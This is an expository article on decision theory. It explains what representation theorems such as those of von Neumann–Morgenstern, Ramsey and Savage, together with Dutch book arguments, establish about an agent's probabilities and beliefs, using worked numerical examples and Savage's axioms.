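# What representation theorems for subjective expected utility guarantee about an agent's beliefs

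## Preferences, probabilities and what a representation theorem says

In decision theory, a representation theorem shows that any agent whose preferences obey certain consistency rules ranks its options in exactly the order given by some mathematical formula. The formula is usually expected utility, which is an average of how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by that result's probability. When the theorem derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of taking them as given, the theory is called subjective expected utility, and economists and philosophers commonly take those probabilities to be the agent's beliefs. An agent in this literature is anything that makes choices, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program.

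If an agent's choices are perfectly consistent, a representation theorem guarantees that at least one probability function fits them. It does not establish that this function represents the agent's actual beliefs, or that those beliefs are accurate or reasonable.

### A decision with numbers

A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the basic terms. Someone planning a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. A state is a way the world might be, which the walker can't control. The two states here are rain and no rain. An outcome is what the walker ends up with, such as being wet. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so each row below is an act.

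| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave it at home | wet (utility 0) | dry and unencumbered (utility 10) |

The figures in the top row come from a probability function, which assigns numbers to events (sets of states) and obeys three laws. No event has a probability below 0. The event that includes every state has probability 1. If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So if rain has probability 0.6, no rain must have probability 0.4. Degrees of belief that obey these laws are called coherent. An agent's actual degree of belief in something, if it has one, is called its credence.

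Utilities are numbers for how much the agent values the outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state:

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the umbrella.

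Suppose the walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between them change, with scores of 8 for dry and unencumbered, 4 for encumbered, and 2 for wet. Taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the recommendation changes to leaving it. Expected utility therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to infer beliefs from choices. Suppose an observer sees the walker pick up the umbrella and wants to know how likely the walker thinks rain is. The choice makes sense only if the walker's probability of rain is at least 1/2 under the first set of utilities, or at least 2/3 under the second. A single choice is evidence about a belief and a desire jointly, and the observer cannot separate them without either many more choices or some assumptions.

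### From a ranking to a formula

Representation theorems take an observer's point of view and start with a preference relation, which is the agent's ranking of its options. Here, that ranking means the agent's dispositions to choose, or what it would pick if it faced the choice. Actual choices would be too few, since the theorems need rankings of options that no real agent ever meets.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. The same agent can have different preferences on the two readings. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in his lecture notes on *Preference* that being offered a choice gives an agent new information. An agent offered a strange bet may change its beliefs because of the offer, so its choice need not match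 how it ranked the two options beforehand.

The simplest representation theorem involves no uncertainty and applies to an agent's ranking of a finite list of options. The options can be given numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties, exactly when the ranking is complete (of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). A complete and transitive ranking puts the options in order, with ties allowed, so each can be numbered by its position.

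The representation theorems that matter for belief have this general form: if a preference relation over acts satisfies certain axioms, then there is a probability function P and a utility function *u* such that, for any two acts, the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility. There is usually also a uniqueness clause about how many other pairs of functions would represent the preferences equally well.

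The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. It concerns the agent's ranking, and any process that produced the same ranking would satisfy it, whether careful arithmetic, habit or a stored list of answers. According to another reference article, *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility", and they need not even have the concept. Schwarz compares utility and credence to length. A pencil is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long, but neither number is in the pencil. Likewise, a credence of 1/2 is not a number written in the head. Some non-numerical fact about the agent has to make 1/2 the right number and 3/4 the wrong one. The hope behind the theorems is that preferences supply such facts.

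### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern is the easiest case to follow in full. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are options with a stated probability for each prize. Because the probabilities are given, we only need to find the agent's utilities.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can find where Bangkok falls between the other two by offering a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

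This procedure assumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility, which appears to be the point in dispute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with four conditions on the person's ranking of lotteries. Two of them are completeness and transitivity.

The next axiom, continuity, guarantees that adjusting the odds can reach a point where the agent is indifferent. If the agent ranks Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as Bangkok. This means no prize can be so bad that the agent refuses every gamble containing it, however small the chance. People who object that nobody would accept a chance of death for $10 would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, and crossing a road carries a small chance of death.

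Independence is the axiom most responsible for the expected-utility formula, and it has attracted the most famous counterexample. It requires that if two lotteries are each mixed with the same third lottery at the same odds, the agent ranks the mixtures the way it ranked the originals. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break this rule. With a hundred tickets in the draw, they prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet they also prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, where all the other tickets pay nothing. Set the utility of nothing at 0. The first preference then requires 0.34 × *u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both. Whether such people are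 irrational is still disputed, but the axioms exclude their preferences, which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility over these prizes.

Given the axioms, the proof is mostly routine. We give the best prize utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each prize in between is exactly as good as some lottery over the best and the worst, and we set its utility to the chance of the best prize in that lottery. Independence lets us replace each prize in a more complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery, which gives a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. We also assume that the agent cares only about the overall chances and not about the number of draws. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom, while other presentations build it into the set-up. This lottery of lotteries then reduces to a single lottery over the best and worst prizes, and its chance of the best prize is the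 original lottery's expected utility. For instance, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, so its expected utility is 3/8. Since the agent always prefers a larger chance of the best prize, it ranks every lottery by its expected utility.

Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they have such a utility function. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) sets out a formal version that a computer can check. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. For the same reason, we can't use these numbers to compare people. Of two travellers with identical preferences, one might love Cardiff while the other thinks it only the least bad option.

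This theorem establishes nothing about the agent's beliefs. The probabilities are given as part of the lotteries, and the method works only if the agent believes them. Suppose the traveller distrusts the organisers and thinks that a stated 3/4 chance of Cardiff is only a 1/2 chance. The procedure still puts Bangkok at 3/4 on the scale, when the traveller's own probability would put it at 1/2. Most decisions also come with no stated chances. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to that day.

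### Getting the probabilities out as well

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already seen how to do without stated chances in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931. He started with a proposition the agent does not care about, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting a good prize if the proposition is true and a bad one if it is false, and the reverse. Its credence in the proposition must then be 1/2, so we can use bets on the proposition, like bets on a fair coin, to measure the agent's utilities. We can then work out its credences from its preferences among other bets. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome with utility 6 for certain and a bet that yields utility 10 if it rains and 0 if not, its credence in rain is 0.6. Ramsey gave no full proof. Working independently, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti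 gave a classic account of probability as a person's degree of belief in *La prévision* (1937). He had shown in earlier papers that someone who avoids bets that lose whatever happens must have coherent degrees of belief. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof of their theorem in the 1947 edition. The statistician Leonard Savage combined these ideas in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and his theorem became the standard version. It derives both a probability function and a utility function from axioms on preferences over acts.

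Ramsey's method uses the expected-utility rule, which normally derives choices from beliefs and desires, to work backwards from an agent's choices to its beliefs. It assumes that the agent follows the rule and that its credences obey the laws of probability. Schwarz doesn't find this suspicious, because measuring anything unobservable requires some assumption about how it relates to what we can observe. But we can trust the credence of 0.6 only as far as we can trust these assumptions.

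### Four claims about one agent

Suppose the walker's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and the resulting probability function gives rain 0.6. The further claim that the walker "believes" rain is 60% likely could mean four different things, and people writing about this often shift from one meaning to another.

One is that the walker can be represented as having that belief, which is what the theorem guarantees. This is a fact about the pattern of preferences, and it holds however the pattern came about.

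Another claim is that the walker actually has a credence of 0.6 in rain, which a psychologist might cite to explain why the walker took the umbrella. This does not follow from the mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on expected utility notes that anyone who can be represented as maximising expected utility with coherent credences can also be represented as maximising something else with incoherent credences.

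A third claim is that the walker ought to have the belief. Perhaps rationality requires preferences that satisfy the axioms, and therefore coherent credences of some sort. It is a much stronger claim that the walker, having seen this morning's forecast, ought to have a credence of 0.6 rather than 0.2.

The last is that the belief is accurate, meaning close to the truth, and this depends on the weather. If it rains on only one in ten of the days when the walker gives rain a 60% chance, the walker is badly wrong but may still satisfy every axiom on preferences.

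The philosopher Lyle Zynda's formulation of the standard argument from representation theorems, which Briggs (2014) adapts in *Day 2* to cover utilities, has three premises. The first, the Rationality Condition, is that the axioms of expected utility theory are the axioms of rational preference. The second, Representability, is that anyone whose preferences obey those axioms can be represented as having coherent credences and preferring acts with higher expected utility. The third, the Reality Condition, is that anyone who can be represented this way really does have such credences and preferences. The conclusion is that people who fail to prefer acts with higher expected utility violate some axiom of rational preference. Only Representability is a theorem. The other two premises need philosophical argument, and both are controversial. The argument does not depend on whether a person's credences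 are accurate.

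## Dutch books and the laws of probability

A more direct argument for coherent credences uses bets instead of axioms on preferences. If the prices at which an agent will bet break the laws of probability, someone who knows only those prices can arrange a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which the agent loses money in every state. Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing in "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti went further by identifying degrees of belief with betting prices.

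### Prices that guarantee a loss

A bet on a proposition pays a stake, *S*, if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent treats *qS* as the fair price, meaning it is equally willing to buy or sell the bet for that amount, then *q* is its betting quotient for the proposition. With a $1 stake, the quotient is the fair price in dollars.

De Finetti proved the Dutch book theorem, which is that if a set of betting quotients breaks the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients is a Dutch book. The converse theorem is that if the quotients obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those quotients is a Dutch book. Ramsey seems to have known the converse too, as Alan Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*, but there is no record of a proof by him. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955.

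Suppose an agent betting on a football match has betting quotients of 0.3 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.5 for "home win or draw". A match can't end in both a home win and a draw, so the last figure should be 0.6. A bookmaker sells the agent $1 bets on a home win and on a draw for $0.60 in total, and buys a $1 bet on "home win or draw" from the agent for $0.50.

| Result | Bet on a win, bought for $0.30 | Bet on a draw, bought for $0.30 | Bet on "win or draw", sold for $0.50 | Agent's total |
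|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Draw | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Home defeat | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The payoffs cancel because the two bets the agent bought pay it a total of $1 in exactly the cases where it must pay $1 on the bet it sold. The agent therefore loses the difference in price. If the agent's quotient for "home win or draw" were too high, say 0.7, the bookmaker would reverse every trade and the agent would again lose 10 cents. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar staked, which here is 10 cents on $3.

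Violations of the other two laws are easier to exploit. An agent whose quotient for a certainty is 0.9 will sell, for 90 cents, a bet that is certain to pay $1. An agent with a negative quotient will pay someone to take a bet that cannot lose that person money.

The converse has a short proof. Suppose the agent's quotients come from a probability function P. A $1 bet on H at the price P(H) gains 1 − P(H) if H is true and loses P(H) if it is false, so its expected value is

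P(H) × (1 − P(H)) − (1 − P(H)) × P(H) = 0

The expected value of several bets together is the sum of their expected values, so any finite collection of bets at these prices also has an expected value of 0. A Dutch book loses money in every state, so its expected value would be negative, and therefore none can be made at these prices.

De Finetti also found a geometrical proof of both theorems, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* sets out. An agent with a quotient of 0.51 for rain and 0.51 for no rain corresponds to the point (0.51, 0.51) on a graph. Rain is the point (1, 0), and no rain is the point (0, 1). The pairs that obey the laws of probability form the straight line between these two points. The agent's point is just off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The direction from there to the agent's point gives the stakes for a Dutch book, which here are equal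 bets on rain and on no rain. The agent pays $1.02 for a pair of bets that always pays $1. With more propositions, the line becomes a solid shape with the possible states at its corners, and the same method works.

Together, the theorems show that a set of betting quotients is safe from every Dutch book if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) treats this equivalence as a representation theorem in its own right, with betting prices in place of preferences.

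The converse rules out only a guaranteed loss. An agent that gives probability 0 to something possible will sell a bet on it for nothing, and can then lose but never gain. In 1955 Abner Shimony showed that an agent can avoid such bets only if it is never certain of anything that could be false. Hájek points out that this stricter condition conflicts with the usual rule for learning from evidence, which makes agents certain of whatever they learn.

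### Changing beliefs over time

Conditionalization is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing more, should change its credence in A to its earlier conditional probability of A given E. That probability, written P(A | E), is P(A and E) divided by P(E). David Lewis constructed a Dutch book against agents that plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

The following weather example uses numbers from William Talbott's supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology. An agent has a credence of 0.2 that it will rain tomorrow, 0.2 that tonight's forecast will predict rain, and 0.1 that both will happen. Its probability of rain given a forecast of rain is therefore 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. But the agent plans to raise its credence in rain to 0.6 if the forecast predicts rain.

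Before the forecast, the bookmaker sells the agent, for $0.02, a bet that pays $0.10 if the forecast predicts rain. The bookmaker also buys a $1 bet on rain from the agent for $0.50, on the condition that the bet is cancelled and the $0.50 refunded if the forecast does not predict rain. If the forecast does predict rain, the bookmaker then sells the agent an ordinary $1 bet on rain at the agent's new price of $0.60.

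| | No rain forecast | Rain forecast, and it rains | Rain forecast, and it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bet on the forecast | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Conditional bet on rain, sold for $0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Later bet on rain, bought for $0.60 | no bet | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Agent's total | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

When the forecast predicts rain, the agent loses $0.10, because it has sold a bet for $0.50 and bought it back for $0.60. The small bet on the forecast spreads that loss so that the agent also loses when no rain is forecast. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) describes the flaw as a gap between today's price and the expected future price. Today the agent would pay $0.20 for a $1 bet on rain. If it conditionalizes when the forecast does not predict rain, it will pay $0.125 in that case, so the average price it expects to pay tomorrow is 0.2 × 0.60 +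 0.8 × 0.125 = $0.22. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that agents that plan to conditionalize are safe from books of this kind.

This argument needs more assumptions than the one about a single time. The bookmaker has to know in advance that the agent will move to 0.6 and not to 0.4, because that determines which side of each bet to offer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen therefore objected that the argument doesn't show that agents must conditionalize. If an agent has no plan and simply finds itself at 0.6 after the forecast, no strategy chosen beforehand guarantees a profit. Hájek replies that a bookmaker might still make the right trades by luck, which is true, but nothing about the agent's earlier state made those trades right. It is safer to conclude that an agent that plans how to update should plan to conditionalize, which is how *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization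 and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the rule.

The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one will be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, J. Dmitri Gallow has shown that when they overlap, even agents that conditionalize can face a Dutch book. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and the agent gives each door 1/3. A host will truthfully announce either "door 1 or 2" or "door 2 or 3". If the agent conditionalizes on the content of the announcement, its credence in door 2 will rise to 1/2 either way. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on door 2 from the agent for 33 cents beforehand and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards. To avoid this, the agent should conditionalize on the fact that the host made that announcement. The host makes only one, so these facts form a partition. If the host picks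 at random when the prize is behind door 2, the agent's credence in door 2 stays at 1/3.

Lewis's theorem also assumes that whatever the agent learns is true. Pettigrew observes in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020) that most people would deny that they are right whenever they become certain of something. Michael Rescorla proves a version without this assumption in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022). His *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* covers evidence that had a prior probability of 0, for which the usual formula would divide by zero.

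A bigger worry is that the same method seems to support an implausible principle. Van Fraassen used it to defend Reflection, which says that, on the supposition that an agent will later have credence *r* in a proposition, the agent's current credence in that proposition should be *r*. David Christensen's counterexample is a person who has just taken a drug that will make them believe, in an hour, that they can fly. They obviously shouldn't treat that future belief as evidence that they will be able to fly. According to Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), some philosophers conclude that something is wrong with all Dutch book arguments that use bets made at different times.

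One possible answer is that the drug changes the person's beliefs without giving them any evidence. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* shows that a version of Reflection restricted to planned responses to evidence is equivalent to conditionalization. *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency* (2014) proposes a stricter test, on which an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. On this test, the argument for the laws of probability succeeds and the argument for Reflection fails, but the paper does not settle whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds. The case for conditionalization is therefore weaker than the case for coherent credences at a single time.

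### From the theorem to the argument

The theorems are not in dispute, but they are about prices. To conclude that rational agents have coherent credences, we need several further premises:

- An agent's credences equal its betting quotients.
- The agent values money linearly, so a second dollar is worth as much to it as the first.
- Bets that are acceptable singly are acceptable together. Hájek calls this the package principle, and states it as the claim that a collection of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth.
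- It is irrational to be open to a sure loss.

The argument also needs the converse theorem, that coherent agents are not open to sure losses. Otherwise, avoiding sure losses would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek compares this to arguing for a rule on the grounds that everyone who breaks it will eventually die, when everyone who follows it will die too.

#### Do credences equal betting quotients?

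Schwarz notes that an agent may be confident of a proposition, such as "I won't bet today", and still have good reason not to bet on it, because placing the bet would make it false.

Mathematical claims are a more serious problem. Suppose an agent has to quote a price for a bet on an unproved conjecture. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so any price between 0 and 1 exposes the agent to a sure loss. But if the evidence is evenly balanced, a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than 0 or 1. The usual reply is that coherence is an ideal for agents that know every logical truth. This reply preserves the conclusion, but makes it a much weaker criticism of agents that fall short of the ideal.

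The premise may also assume part of what the argument is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with observing that the premise builds in a link between an agent's credence in a proposition and its credence in the negation. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and considers paying *q* for a $1 bet on rain. The agent would gain 1 − *q* if it rains and lose *q* if it doesn't. Weighted by the agent's credences, the bet is worth 0.3(1 − *q*) − 0.5*q*, which is 0 when *q* is 0.375. By the same method, the agent's fair price for a bet on no rain is 0.625. These prices add up to 1, so no bookmaker can exploit them, even though the agent's credences are incoherent.

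#### Money and packages of bets

Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) describes someone who has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a $6 cab. This person would risk $1 on a die landing six for the chance to win $6, and would take the same bet on a five. They would refuse the two bets together, because losing both would mean walking home. Nothing is wrong with their beliefs about the die, because the value they place on each bet depends on whether they also hold the other.

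The standard response is to make the bets pay in units of utility. Hájek objects that utility is usually defined with a representation theorem, which already provides a coherent probability function, so the Dutch book would add nothing. Armendt thinks rough comparisons of value are enough, because the betting story is only meant as an illustration.

Even if bets pay in utility, the package principle can be questioned. An agent that has bought the two single bets on the football match for 60 cents can see that selling the combined bet for 50 cents would guarantee a loss. It could refuse to sell without changing its opinion of any bet considered alone. Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher rejected the package principle.

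Armendt replies that the natural reason to value two bets at less than the sum of their values is that losing both would hurt more than twice as much as losing one. That would also be a reason to demand better odds when the stakes double. But the argument has already assumed that an agent's quotients don't depend on the stakes, so the critic should have objected to that assumption. I think this is a good reply, but Armendt admits that it isn't a proof and that it doesn't cover agents that value the pair at more than the sum.

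The principle looks false for infinite collections of bets. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the others, but taking them all gets her expelled. This weakens the Dutch book argument for extending the addition law to infinitely many events. De Finetti and Savage both declined to treat that extension as a requirement on rational belief.

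#### Is it irrational to be open to a sure loss?

Hájek pointed out that for any incoherent agent there is also a set of bets that guarantees a gain. If the bookmaker takes the opposite side of every bet on the football match, the agent sells the single bets for $0.60, buys the combined bet for $0.50, and gains 10 cents whatever happens. Hájek calls this a Czech book. It is unclear why the sure losses should count for more than the sure gains.

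His own answer is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent with quotients of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 considers the single bets fair at 30 cents each and the combined bet a bargain at 50 cents, so it makes the same guaranteed gain. But it would refuse to sell the combined bet for 50 cents, so it avoids the guaranteed loss.

A more basic objection is that most people never meet such a bookmaker, and can decline to bet if they do. Hájek compares the argument to avoiding Venice because you might die there. Whether a possible loss matters depends on how likely it is and what else is at stake. A certain loss can also be the better choice, as when the alternative to losing a penny is a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars.

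Maher argued that choosing a dominated act is irrational, but accepting a sure loss is not in itself irrational. An act is dominated if some other available act does better in every state. In the weather example, once the forecast has predicted rain, the agent is 58 cents ahead but owes $1 if it rains. Making the last trade means losing 2 cents for certain. Refusing means losing 42 cents if it rains and keeping 58 cents if it doesn't. The trade is not dominated, because refusing would be worse if it rained. Maher also argued, developing a point by Isaac Levi, that an agent might foresee the whole sequence and refuse the early bets. Skyrms replied that a bookmaker can arrange the offers so that the agent loses anyway.

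### Dutch books as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders accept that the loss of money only illustrates a flaw that the agent would have even if nobody offered it a bet. Skyrms attributes this reading to Ramsey, who wrote that such an agent's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the football example, the two single bets together pay $1 in the same cases as the combined bet. So they are the same option under two descriptions, but the agent values it at 60 cents under one and 50 cents under the other. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing".

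This avoids the objections about refusing bets, unlikely bookmakers and guaranteed gains. It still needs the package principle, because the agent counts as valuing the pair at 60 cents only if we may add the two prices. It also fits some violations better than others. Susan Vineberg gives the example of someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and is less than certain that it is true. Their credence is incoherent, but they need not have evaluated anything twice.

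It is also unclear whether the flaw is in the agent's beliefs. If someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q", the mistake seems to be about what is true, and Christensen (1996) doubts that it can be a defect in the person's preferences. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to remove the link to preferences by treating a credence as the betting quotient that the agent regards as fair. Incoherent quotients cannot all be fair, so an agent that regards them all as fair is committed to something impossible. But someone with a credence of 0.5 in an unproved conjecture may know that 0.5 is not a fair quotient for it.

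Christensen's version considers "simple agents", which value only money and value it linearly. He argues that their incoherent beliefs are defective because they justify a set of bets that is bound to lose, and that the same beliefs must be defective in everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that beliefs don't justify bets without some preferences, so the example shows a defect only in the combination of beliefs and preferences. That seems right to me, and it makes the argument's conclusion conditional. If an agent's credences set its prices, and it prices a set of bets at the sum of their individual prices, then incoherent credences make its evaluations inconsistent. The argument doesn't show that incoherent credences are irrational in an agent whose beliefs and choices are connected in some other way.

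### What the theorem leaves open

The Dutch book theorem restricts an agent's credences only through the prices the agent sets for bets. It does not show that the agent's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The argument assumes the rule for pricing bets, whereas Savage's theorem derives the expected-utility formula.

An agent can therefore be safe from every Dutch book and still not maximise expected utility. It might quote coherent prices for $1 bets on every event, but have the preferences Allais described when thousands of dollars are at stake. It might also have no preference between two careers, even after one salary is raised slightly, which violates completeness. This leaves open whether a money pump could exploit such preferences. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer accurate credences to inaccurate ones.

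## Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem rests on seven axioms, P1 to P7, about an agent's ranking of acts. Unlike the Dutch book arguments, it makes no assumptions about betting prices or the value of money.

Savage's theorem relies mainly on two simple kinds of act, as *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state, so an agent's ranking of constant acts shows how it ranks outcomes. A bet gives one outcome if an event happens and another if it doesn't. If two bets have the same prizes, the agent's preference between them shows which event it considers more likely.

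In the formulas below, *f*, *g* and *h* are acts, *x* and *y* are outcomes, and A, B and E are events. *f* ≽ *g* means the agent ranks *f* at least as high as *g*, and *f* ≻ *g* means the agent strictly prefers *f* to *g*. An outcome written alone, such as *x*, stands for the constant act that always gives *x*. The act *f*E*h* gives *f*'s outcome if E happens and *h*'s outcome if it doesn't, so *x*A*y* is a bet that gives *x* if A happens and *y* if not.

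### The axioms of rational preference

Savage's defenders present P1 to P4 and P7 as requirements of rationality. Most of the examples use a race between three horses, A, B and C.

P1 (ordering): the agent's ranking is complete and transitive.

*f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*; and if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h*

Under P1, an agent that prefers a $100 bet on A to one on B, and the one on B to one on C, must prefer the bet on A to the one on C. Completeness, the most disputed part of P1, requires the agent to compare even bets on unrelated matters, such as an election and a coin toss. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* questions whether agents can always do this.

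P2, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event E does not occur, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.

*f*E*h* ≽ *g*E*h* if and only if *f*E*h′* ≽ *g*E*h′*

If an agent would rather have $100 on A than $100 on B, it must also prefer $100 on "A or C" to $100 on "B or C". Both options pay the same if C wins, so that case makes no difference to the choice.

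Savage's illustration was a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so concludes that he should buy it. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that this is an example of the rule against choosing a dominated act rather than of P2. The businessman compares only two acts, while P2 requires consistent preferences across four acts.

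P2 lets us define preference given an event. An agent prefers *f* to *g* given E if *f*E*h* ≻ *g*E*h*, and P2 ensures that the choice of *h* doesn't matter. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event. The theorem assigns probability 0 to null events, but the agent need not consider them impossible. In an example from Pawitan and Lee, someone doesn't care what happens to their wealth after they die, so every event in which they die is null. The theorem would assign probability 0 to their death even if they fully expected to die.

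P3 (state independence): the agent ranks outcomes the same way given any event that isn't null.

If E is not null, then *x*E*h* ≽ *y*E*h* if and only if *x* ≽ *y*

An agent that prefers lemonade to cocoa must still prefer lemonade given that the weather is cold. Most people would violate this requirement, so the outcomes have to be more specific, such as "lemonade in hot weather".

P4 (independence of belief from prizes): the event an agent prefers to bet on does not depend on the prize.

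If *x* ≻ *y* and *x′* ≻ *y′*, then *x*A*y* ≽ *x*B*y* if and only if *x′*A*y′* ≽ *x′*B*y′*

An agent that would rather have $100 on B than on A must also rather have $200 on B than on A.

Under P7 (strong dominance), if *f* is at least as good as every outcome that *g* might give, then *f* is at least as good as *g*. Likewise, if *f* is no better than each outcome that *g* might give, then *f* is no better than *g*.

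If *f* ≽ *g*(*s*) given E for every state *s* in E, then *f* ≽ *g* given E

Under P7, if an agent would rather have $50 than any prize a game could pay, it can't prefer the game to $50. P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Lorenz Hartmann showed in 2020 that P3 follows from the other axioms when they include P7.

### The structural axioms

P5 and P6 are structural axioms. They guarantee that the agent's ranking is rich enough for the proof, and an agent that violates them need not be irrational.

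P5 (non-triviality): the agent prefers some outcome to some other outcome.

For some *x* and *y*, *x* ≻ *y*

An agent that is indifferent between $100 and nothing, and between every other pair of outcomes, will also be indifferent between all bets. It might still have opinions about the race, but its preferences would not reveal them.

Under P6 (small-event continuity), if the agent prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them would not alter the preference.

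If *f* ≻ *g*, then for any *x* there are events E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which will happen, such that *x*Eᵢ*f* ≻ *g* and *f* ≻ *x*Eᵢ*g* for every *i*

Someone who prefers a free holiday to $10 must still prefer the holiday if it would turn into a disaster whenever a long enough series of coin tosses all came up heads.

P6 implies that no outcome can be infinitely better or worse than another, which is the same requirement as von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, describes an economist who accepts all the other axioms but would not stake her life against a penny at any odds, and shows how to represent such preferences with infinitely small probabilities. P6 also implies that there are infinitely many states, since it must always be possible to find smaller events. The usual defence, given in the Stanford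 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we can divide any event in two by supposing that someone also tosses a coin, and can repeat this as often as we like.

### From preferences to probabilities

Savage first defines "at least as likely" in terms of preference. For an agent that prefers $100 to nothing, A is at least as likely as B if the agent ranks "$100 if A" at least as high as "$100 if B". P4 ensures that other prizes would give the same result.

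The other axioms make this order behave like a comparison of probabilities. P1 makes it complete and transitive. P3 ensures that no event is less likely than an impossible one, and P5 ensures that a certain event is more likely than an impossible one. P2 gives the order a property that corresponds to the additivity of probabilities. If C can't happen together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

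This order doesn't determine exact probabilities. Suppose an agent considers A the most likely winner, then B, then C, but thinks A is more likely to lose than win. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 fit this ranking, as do 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and both put every combination of horses in the same order. In more complicated cases, an order that satisfies all these conditions may fit no probability function.

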